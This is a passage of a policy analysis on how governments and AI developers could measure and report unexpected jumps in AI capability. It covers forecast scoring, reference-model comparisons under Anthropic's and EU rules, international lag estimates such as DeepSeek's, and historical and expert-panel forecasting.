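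The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the document containing the estimate within five business days of confirming it.

An official could turn such an estimate into a baseline. For example, a company might give a 90% range in January 2027 of October 2027 to October 2028 for reaching its next tier of hacking ability. If a model reaches that tier in July 2027, it is nine months ahead of the range's midpoint, April 2028. Dividing those nine months by the six-month margin on either side of the midpoint gives a surprise of 1.5.

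A company must also review the document at least once a year, date every update and list what changed, so it can't remove an old forecast without leaving a record. Before releasing a model, it must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in ability. When it decides how large a margin for error its safeguards need, it should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A company that keeps crossing tiers earlier than it predicted would have a reason to widen that margin.

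The duty is still a loose tool for detecting surprise. It doesn't specify a confidence level for the ranges, so one company might give a 50% range and another a 95% range without saying so. It requires a date for the next tier but not a score, so a large gain within a tier would go unnoticed. Under the Code, the AI Office will also treat information about future developments as "subject to change". That is fair to companies whose plans shift, but it gives companies an excuse for any forecast that turns out wrong.

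The Code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, although ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way to show compliance with the law. Meta declined to sign it. Developers also send their forecasts to the EU, so the US and Chinese governments would receive them only under a further agreement.

Companies sometimes warn the public as well. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI told Axios that it expected forthcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk, and it made the same prediction in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. OpenAI's safety rules, as quoted by the technology news site BGR, define a "High" model as one that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI has since treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, according to its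 *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

The warning came true, and it gave governments time to prepare. But it's hard to judge how good the forecast was, because OpenAI said only "upcoming models", without a date or a probability. The forecast could have failed only if progress had stopped. OpenAI also decides for itself when to treat a model as High, so it was judging its own forecast.

### How to avoid ever being surprised

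If a company must alert its government, and perhaps a foreign rival, when a result is surprising, it has a reason to give its forecast very wide margins of error, or to predict a result so high that the real one is sure to fall short. A company looking for investors may prefer to forecast low, so that an ordinary model looks like a major advance.

Statisticians have a way to make all three expensive. The *interval score* charges a forecaster for the width of the range and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside it:

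interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the outcome from the range

A lower score is better. α is the probability that the outcome falls outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90% range, so each point by which the outcome misses the range adds 20 to the forecast's score. The table applies the rule to four forecasts of a test on which the model then scores 70. It calculates surprise using the middle of the range as the expected result.

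| 90% range | Width | Penalty | Interval score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 200 | 220 | 2.0 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 200 | 220 | −2.0 |

Only the range of 40 to 60 leads to a warning. The company that said 0 to 100 avoids one, but its penalty is two and a half times that of the company that said 40 to 80. The company that aimed too high gets the same penalty as the one that aimed too low.

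Multiplying misses by 20 means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the range they believe. Suppose a forecaster has set the top of the range at 60 but privately thinks there is a 10% chance of a higher score. Raising the top to 61 adds one point to the penalty for certain but removes about 20 × 0.10 = 2 points on average. Raising it further is worthwhile until the chance of a higher score falls to 5%, which is where the top of a 90% range should be. The same reasoning applies to the bottom of the range.

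A single score can mislead, however. In the table, the useless range of 0 to 100 scores better than the serious attempt of 40 to 60. If the serious forecaster's ranges are always 20 points wide and miss by ten points one time in ten, their average penalty is 40, while the penalty for the useless range is always 100. Officials would need many forecasts to see this difference, and a company may release only a few major models a year. They could ask for forecasts on many tests of each model, but a model that is stronger than expected will probably exceed most of the forecasts at once, so forecasts on thirty tests of one model provide much less evidence than thirty independent forecasts.

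Scoring also has no effect unless a bad score has consequences for the company. A company that would rather not tell a rival about its best model might happily accept a worse score, such as 100 points instead of 40. A regulator could respond by rejecting ranges above a certain width, or by requiring stronger safeguards from companies whose forecasts are too vague to plan around.

It's also true that no one can score a forecast that stays secret. A company could write ten forecasts and publish the one that came closest, or write one after seeing the result and backdate it. Depositing the forecast with a regulator before training begins would prevent backdating, as would publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. But the company could still deposit ten versions and reveal only one, so the rules would have to allow a single forecast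 per test and require the company to reveal it. The rules would also have to name the tests, or a developer could build an excellent record on log-perplexity without ever forecasting hacking ability.

An AI company also has some control over the outcome, which weather forecasters don't. If a model looks likely to exceed the predicted range, the company can test it with fewer tools or less computing and report a score that fits. A deposited forecast should therefore fix how the model will be tested as well as the predicted range, and someone other than the company should run the test.

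## The case for comparison with the previous model

A government that distrusts everyone's forecasts can ignore them and test a new model beside an older one, the reference model. Nobody has to register a prediction or agree on a curve. Officials need two models and one set of tests, and the result is a subtraction:

gain = new model's score − reference model's score

Using the same tests on both models also removes some errors. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answers in the marking key, both models lose points on them, and most of the error cancels out when their scores are compared. The comparison also helps decide how much scrutiny a release needs. If people can already buy a model that finds serious flaws in bank software, a second model that does it equally well adds less danger than the first did, and a regulator can concentrate on whatever is new.

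The comparison still relies on a forecast. Treating any large gain as unexpected means predicting that the new model will score the same as the old one, which is the minimal forecast that Zhao and colleagues expected others to beat. When the best ECI score rises by about 15 points a year, this prediction is nearly always too low. A reference model is better suited to deciding whether earlier safety work still covers a new model, which is its main use under Anthropic's and the EU's rules.

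### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic decided when to repeat its full set of safety tests by comparing a model with the last one that had gone through them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the tests if the model was "notably more capable" than that earlier one. A model qualified if its gain on automated tests, in areas relevant to catastrophic risk, was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in *effective compute*. It could also qualify after six months, because better prompting, tools and fine-tuning would have accumulated by then. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no precise way to measure those improvements.

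Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with K times the training compute, effective compute has risen K-fold. If a company doubles its training compute and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold (2 × 2).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute would take 12 × log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 7.6 months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit would be reached first.

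The interval between rounds of tests was originally three months. Anthropic lengthened it in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, because it wanted to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. A longer interval delays the comparison but may also improve it.

The 2026 policy has neither the multiple nor the six-month rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any newly deployed model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same for an internal model within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose significantly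 greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any of those already analysed.

Anthropic doesn't attach a number to "significantly", so outsiders can't predict when the rule will apply. They could hardly have checked the old rule either, because effective compute depended on private training records and Anthropic called the best way to measure it an open research question.

### When the EU lets a company skip tests

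The EU's Code of Practice uses reference models to spare companies some work. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets the conditions that Samwald and colleagues set out:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
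- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the model. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have this knowledge of its own models, but for a rival's model it would need everything required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, so in practice most reference models will be the company's own.

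According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company that meets the conditions needn't hire independent external evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says it needn't publish summaries of its safety documents either. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and puts similar safeguards on the others, it has little more to do for them.

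The benchmark condition is very strict if taken literally. If a new model and its reference are equally able and take ten independent tests, the new model has about a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of scoring higher on at least one. The condition is workable only because it allows for a margin of error and makes an exception for minor gains, both of which the company initially applies itself. However, Samwald and colleagues tell companies to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, which should stop companies from treating every unwelcome result as noise.

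### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document it published with the model in May, relies heavily on comparison with a reference model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, so it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. It did not ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from the model, or run trials to measure how much the model improves people's performance.

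The automated biology tests mostly support that decision. Of the 21 scores Anthropic lists for both models, Opus 4.8's was lower in 16 cases, equal in three and higher in two. Anthropic argued that neither of the higher scores meant a material increase in risk.

One apparent gain came from a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. The new model, Opus 4.8, succeeded for seven out of ten pathogens, and the older Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach which the automated marking script wrongly penalised. If so, the apparent gain came from an error in the older model's score. An older score that was too high would instead hide a real gain.

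The other was a test of ranking RNA sequences by how well they would work. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 across the whole set, against 0.768 for Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview designed a better top sequence. Earlier system cards had reported only those two measures. Anthropic now added the ranking of the best sequences and the median quality of the designs, because these separated recent models better, and Mythos Preview led on both. The new measures may well be more informative, but choosing measures by how they separate the models under comparison lets a company influence the conclusion, much as choosing a trend line does.

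If Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview as a reference model under the EU Code, it would have had to explain away the same two scores. A difference of seven pathogens out of ten is not minor, so its case would have depended on the claim that the marking was wrong.

### Many small steps

Comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor can miss a large change spread over several releases. The ECI's thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026 lasted seven to eight weeks each on average. A single developer can release models almost as quickly. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, an average of about nine weeks per release.

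If scores rise steadily by 15 points a year and a company releases a model every seven weeks, each model gains 15 × 7 ÷ 52 ≈ 2 points over the previous one. A rule that requires a warning after a gain of 5 points between models would never produce one, even though scores would rise by 15 points over the year. More generally, if progress is steady at b points a year, a threshold of T points is never reached when releases come less than T ÷ b years apart. In this example, that is 5 ÷ 15 of a year, or four months. A company could also deliberately stay below the threshold by releasing an intermediate version.

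Lowering the trigger doesn't solve the problem. If each score has a margin of error of 3 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. A real step of 2 points would often be indistinguishable from no change, and a 1-point trigger would respond mostly to noise.

The remedy is to keep the same reference model until the total gain reaches the trigger, then fully assess the new model and make it the reference. The table shows a year of steady progress with a 5-point trigger.

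| Release | Week | Gain over previous model | Gain since last full assessment | Full assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 21 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 28 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 42 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 7 | 49 | 2 | 2 | No |

Anthropic's old rule compared a new model with the last one to have had the full tests. The EU Code appears to work similarly, in that a model that skipped part of the assessment can't serve as the reference for the next one. A company therefore can't have a long series of models that each skip tests based on a comparison with the one before.

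Anthropic's current rule offers less protection, because even a short analysis in a system card can count as a public analysis of a model's risks. The reference can then rise with every release, and a series of small gains might never require an analysis between reports. The regular Risk Reports limit how much these gains can add up. At 15 points a year, models would improve by about 4 points between reports three months apart and 7.5 points between reports six months apart.

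Someone has to keep the old reference model running and retest it with current tools. Otherwise, the new model will benefit from a better scaffold as well as from better abilities. Officials may also need harder tests as new models near the maximum score, and the reference model may score zero on those.

An alternative is to add up the gain at each release, using whichever tests suit each pair of models. On a single scale the sum is the same as the direct comparison, because the intermediate scores cancel:

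(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + (C₃ − C₂) = C₃ − C₀

But the errors accumulate if every step uses fresh tests. If each step has an independent margin of 4.2 points, a total gain of 14 points over seven steps has a margin of 4.2 × √7 ≈ 11 points. Retesting the original reference model would keep the margin at 4.2.

The more serious problem is that ordinary progress sets off the warning system. Both full assessments in the table happen in a year when every model was exactly on trend. A reference model that never changes is worse still. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Since frontier models keep improving, the promise will soon cover every new one. That is a sensible safety practice, but a foreign government can't use it to identify which models were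 a surprise.

Officials could subtract the gain expected over the time between the two models. At 15 points a year, the expected gain over 21 weeks is about 6 points, so a 6-point gain would count as zero. But this method uses the trend line again, with the added weakness that the line starts from a single model.

### Which predecessor?

Suppose a developer's previous mid-priced model scored 150, its best released model 158 and its best unreleased model 162. Its new mid-priced model scores 157, which is 7 points above the previous mid-priced model but 1 point below the best released model and 5 below the best unreleased one.

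Opus 4.8 was in this position. Anthropic found it better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its capability tests but weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Comparing it only with Opus 4.7 would have suggested an advance, and Anthropic was right to compare it with its best model when asking whether new dangerous abilities had appeared.

However, that comparison can understate how much a release changes for the public. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as its most capable general-access model to date, so most customers were getting a better model than they had before. Wider access also creates risks, and Anthropic separately considered whether a generally available model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments.

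Safeguards complicate the choice further. Without them, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's hacking tests, but with them the two performed about equally. Samwald and colleagues specify that a comparison under the EU Code uses a single version of each model, so a company has to say which versions it is comparing. The versions without safeguards matter more to a government worried about model theft, because a thief may be able to remove the safeguards.

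Using the best unreleased model as the reference gives the earliest warning if the developer reports that model when first testing it. If the developer waits for a public release, it can truthfully say that the release is no more capable than what it already had, even when everyone else sees a large gain. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models partly addresses this, although the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks.

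### When rivals' models set the standard

A developer can also compare its model with a competitor's and argue that its own adds little to the existing danger. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis* and defines it relative to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic gave up that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

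The new policy sets conditions for using this argument. If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can use these reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even as it proceeds.

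The argument's weak point is the word "unavoidably", because each company's risks are unavoidable only from the point of view of the others. If five companies in turn release a model one point better than the best rival's, the frontier rises by five points and each company can say that it added only one. This is the small-steps problem again, across an industry, and no company can fix it by keeping a better record of its own models. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

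Rivals' progress also affects how long Anthropic will hold back a model that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. ECI records last seven to eight weeks, so that lead could be short. But a company can stay ahead for longer by breaking its own record, and its lead on a general index may differ from its lead in automated research.

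Competitors can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all developers who have such models, or soon will, can show they have contained the risk, it promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay until it does. To apply either promise, Anthropic must know what competitors have built and how well they protect it, and it admits that it will often have to guess.

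## The case for what other states expected

Governments warn each other to prevent misjudgments, which is an argument for measuring surprise by what the receiving government expected. Even if an American company forecast its new model perfectly and the model falls on the trend line, Chinese officials may have believed no American company could build it for another year. They may then conclude that their intelligence has failed, that other American projects are also further along than they thought, and that they must speed up their own. A timely notice could prevent some of that. By the same logic, a model that surprises its American developer but not Chinese officials is unlikely to cause a misunderstanding between the two governments.

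Unlike a public trend line, a state's forecast of its rival is usually secret.

### Three references that come apart

Officials can compare a country's new model with the world's best public model, with the country's own previous best, or with what a rival believes the country can do. Suppose the world's best public model scores 160 on the ECI, and country B's best scores 145. Country A expects B's next model to score 148, give or take 4. B then builds one that scores 157.

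| Reference | Score | B's new model |
|---|---|---|
| The world's public frontier | 160 | 3 points below |
| B's own best model | 145 | 12 points above |
| What A believes B can do | 148 ± 4 | 9 points above, a surprise of 2.25 |

B has not advanced the world frontier, but A badly underestimated B. If scores rise by 15 points a year, A expected a lead of almost ten months but has one of about two and a half. Any export controls or cyber defences that A planned around the longer lead may now be inadequate.

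A state can also set a record by a wide margin without surprising its rival. This happens if A raises the world frontier from 160 to 170 but B had expected 172.

### The shock over DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that anyone could download. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then lost $593 billion in market value in a day, a record for any company (Reuters, *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down*, 2025). Meyer (2025) wrote that the Trump administration "appears to have been blindsided". Trump called DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI (Fortune, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, 2025).

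Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much less surprised. BGR quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, for much less money. Willison quotes him calling DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He thought it was new for a Chinese company to reach that point first. He later told Schneider that many of the misreadings came from people who had missed the earlier steps.

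Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls at the time, so he is not a neutral judge. His comparison also concerned V3, and R1 is harder to dismiss. A January 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released o1 only in December. But on the broader ECI, even DeepSeek's improved R1, released in May 2025, scored 142.2, against 142.8 for o1. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error, but the scores suggest that DeepSeek was months behind OpenAI, not weeks.

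In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. But the American models included GPT-5, which came out in August, so the results don't show how far behind R1 was in January.

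The episode looks fairly ordinary against a longer record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier on the ECI since 2023 by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Officials who knew those figures would have expected a Chinese company to match American models within a year, though perhaps not so cheaply. Nvidia's share price can't replace a written forecast from the administration, because it reflected investors' fears about demand for chips as much as their view of Chinese AI.

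### How far behind is one model?

A single average makes the lag look easier to measure than it is. Most of the evidence concerns *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leading ones are now mostly Chinese, so people often use their lag as a rough guide to China's. The table compares estimates for two of these Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro (April 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026). The estimates come from CAISI (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

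| Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, as interpreted by CAISI | About 2 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI's simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Artificial Analysis index, used by yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
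| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Task length matters too, because a model can have the individual skills and still stall partway through a long task like AISI's simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats its simulation results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer simulations. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not adapt its set-up to them.

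### From a lag to an expected date

A known lag gives officials a rough idea of what a well-informed rival should expect:

expected arrival = date the frontier first reached the level + usual lag

OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on the ECI, on 7 August 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. With that lag, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-5 would be expected by 7 December 2025. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5's score with 151.6 on 20 April 2026, more than four months after that date.

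Part of the error comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the index. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. That is close to the lag implied by the average score gap of 8 points, which is 6.4 months of progress at 15 points a year.

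The rest comes from where the count begins. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open-weight one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro overtook Kimi K2.6's eventual score on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier when it appeared. But it arrived 8.4 months after GPT-5, because the frontier had barely moved between August and November. Officials predicting arrivals should therefore use past waiting times, counted from the release of the model to be matched. With the four-month figure, they would expect a rival's model too soon and might not notice when one came early.

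Based on the average lag of seven months, a Chinese model would have been expected to match GPT-5 around 7 March 2026, about six weeks before Kimi K2.6 appeared. The shortest lag on record is four months, which suggests 7 December 2025 as a warning line. If a Chinese model had matched GPT-5 before then, American officials would have had good reason to ask how its developers had caught up so quickly.

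For hacking, AISI's estimated lag is 4 to 7 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, so an open-weight model with equal hacking skills would be due between 23 August and 23 November. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, which would have put the window between late October and late February. A match in September would be on time by the newer estimate but early by the older one. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat GPT-5.5's unusually large jump. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag on its own hacking index at 6 to 7 months.

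### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The best-documented case of one state misjudging another's technology is the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949. In October 1946, American intelligence had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the analysts then grew more confident and less accurate. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated those dates in a report five days before the test.

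The test came ten months before the earliest date and 46 months before the most probable one. If we take the 36 months between the two dates as the margin, the surprise is 46 ÷ 36 ≈ 1.3. A few weeks later, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". His reason was that the error was only a few months, which he counted from the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

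The analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium, and on the pace of America's own bomb project. They had better evidence from a source at a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States was making only 3 to 5 tons a year. With that much calcium, the Soviets could have been producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys. A government that judges a rival's AI mainly by how many advanced chips it can buy could make the same mistake.

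The Soviets did not announce the test. Burr (2009) reports that an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces on its filters on 3 September. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. More flights, laboratory analysis and secret consultations with Britain followed before Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts who did not know about the detection were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

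The shock helped prompt NSC 68, a US government paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Stalin had hoped to avoid this kind of reaction by keeping the project secret. The episode only partly supports the idea that a rival's surprise is dangerous, because the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly and would probably have rearmed to some extent even if the bomb had arrived when expected.

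### Why the sender can't know, and can't safely ask

A government that must warn its rival of surprising gains has to know what the rival expects. In 1949 Stalin did not know the CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and he would not have wanted to correct it. An American official today would have to guess what Chinese intelligence believes about models that American companies may not have released.

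Asking another state what it expected gives information away, and so does answering. If the United States asks whether China would be surprised by a model that can break into power grids unaided, China learns that the United States may have one. If China answers that it expected such a model, the United States learns how well China's spies are doing. A public statement can also reveal an intelligence capability. When Truman announced the Soviet nuclear test, he withheld the method of detection and the estimated date, but Stalin still learned that the United States could detect such tests.

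States may also lie about a gain. After Truman's announcement, the Soviets tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. A state that learns of another's gain might pretend to be alarmed by something it had long expected in order to win concessions, or claim to have expected a gain that shocked it in order to look well informed.

Different people within a state expect different things. In 1949 the CIA's analysts discounted evidence that its own field officers had collected. A Chinese engineer who reads every American technical paper may expect something very different from the next American model than a general who reads summaries, and the general's expectation may matter more in a crisis.

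### Agreeing on what the other side should expect

The two governments could avoid these problems by agreeing on a public reference and treating it as each side's expectation, whatever their intelligence services privately believe. The rule might require a notice when a Chinese model matches a published American score less than four months after the first American model reached it, or when an American model scores above the upper limit of an agreed trend line. Each government would need only its own result and a public document, and neither would have to reveal its estimates of the other.

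R1 shows why such an agreement would have to name the tests. It would have set off the four-month rule on the benchmarks where it rivalled o1 after about a month, but on the ECI even the improved version had not quite passed o1's score after five months.

Choosing the tests would be difficult. A country whose developers train for public benchmarks can look stronger than it is, but Beijing could not check CAISI's private tests and has little reason to trust them. When CAISI published its 2025 results, the US commerce secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". Allied governments, at least, can share tests. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, using a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 past flaws in the Chrome browser. The US and China might each write half of a new test and keep their questions secret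 until the day of use, but each test could be used only once.

Any notice would still reveal something the sender would rather keep secret, so the sender would have to value the receiver's calm more than that secrecy. Stalin did not. An agreed reference also loses some of the appeal of the receiver's viewpoint, because it measures what a rival ought to expect rather than what it does expect. A model that is exactly on schedule will still shock officials who ignore the published figures, and this rule would not require anyone to warn them.

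## The case for the forecasts of expert panels and prediction platforms

Two governments could ask forecasters for a public expectation if they doubt that a straight trend line can supply one. A good panel publishes its forecasts as probabilities and dates them. Like a trend line, the pooled forecast belongs to neither the developer nor a state. Forecasters can use evidence that a trend line ignores, such as a new data centre or a change in the law. They can also estimate the odds of events that no capability index measures, such as an AI system proving a famous conjecture.

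An expert panel is a fixed group that researchers recruit and survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the best-known panel on AI. Every month, the researchers ask more than 330 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for new forecasts. The panel also includes 60 *superforecasters*, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can post a forecast, and the platform combines them. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays out if an event happens, and the contract's price serves as a rough probability of the event.

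### From many answers to one probability

Suppose five forecasters give an event chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 63%. The mean is 20% and the median is 10%. The highest forecast roughly doubles the mean, but the median would be the same if that forecast were 30% or 90%. The parties would have to agree in advance on which to use, as they would with a trend line.

LEAP asks each person to forecast a quantity, such as a test score, by giving three numbers: a middle estimate, a value with a 25% chance of being too high, and one with a 25% chance of being too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, fits a smooth curve through each person's numbers, draws random samples from everyone's curves and pools them, according to its report *Wave 2* (2025).

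The pooled range is wider than a typical expert's own range because it includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounts for about half of the total variation, so the pooled variance is about twice the typical individual's and the margin of error about √2 ≈ 1.4 times as wide. An official who used a typical expert's own range as the baseline would call too many gains unexpected.

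### Surprise in bits

Dividing by a margin of error doesn't work for an event that either happens or doesn't. Forecasters can use the probability itself:

surprise in bits = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability they gave to what happened. An event with a 50% chance scores 1 bit, and halving the probability adds another bit. An event with a 5% chance scores about 4.3 bits.

For a test score, p should be the chance of a result at least that high, because any exact score is unlikely. At the top of a 90% range, p is then 5%, which also gives 4.3 bits, equivalent to a surprise of 1 on the earlier scale. If the forecasts are sound, a trigger set at 3 bits will produce a false alarm at most one time in eight.

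### How well have forecasters done on AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI results: scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome and the surprise calculated from that probability.

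| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | Specialists | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

A 3-bit trigger would have gone off for three of the four results if officials had relied on the superforecasters, and for one if they had relied on the specialists. Better language models help with all four results, so the results are not independent, and the table is weaker evidence of bias than four independent failures would be.

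Other forecasts have missed in the same direction. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that the result fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". His own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither reached 2 bits of surprise.

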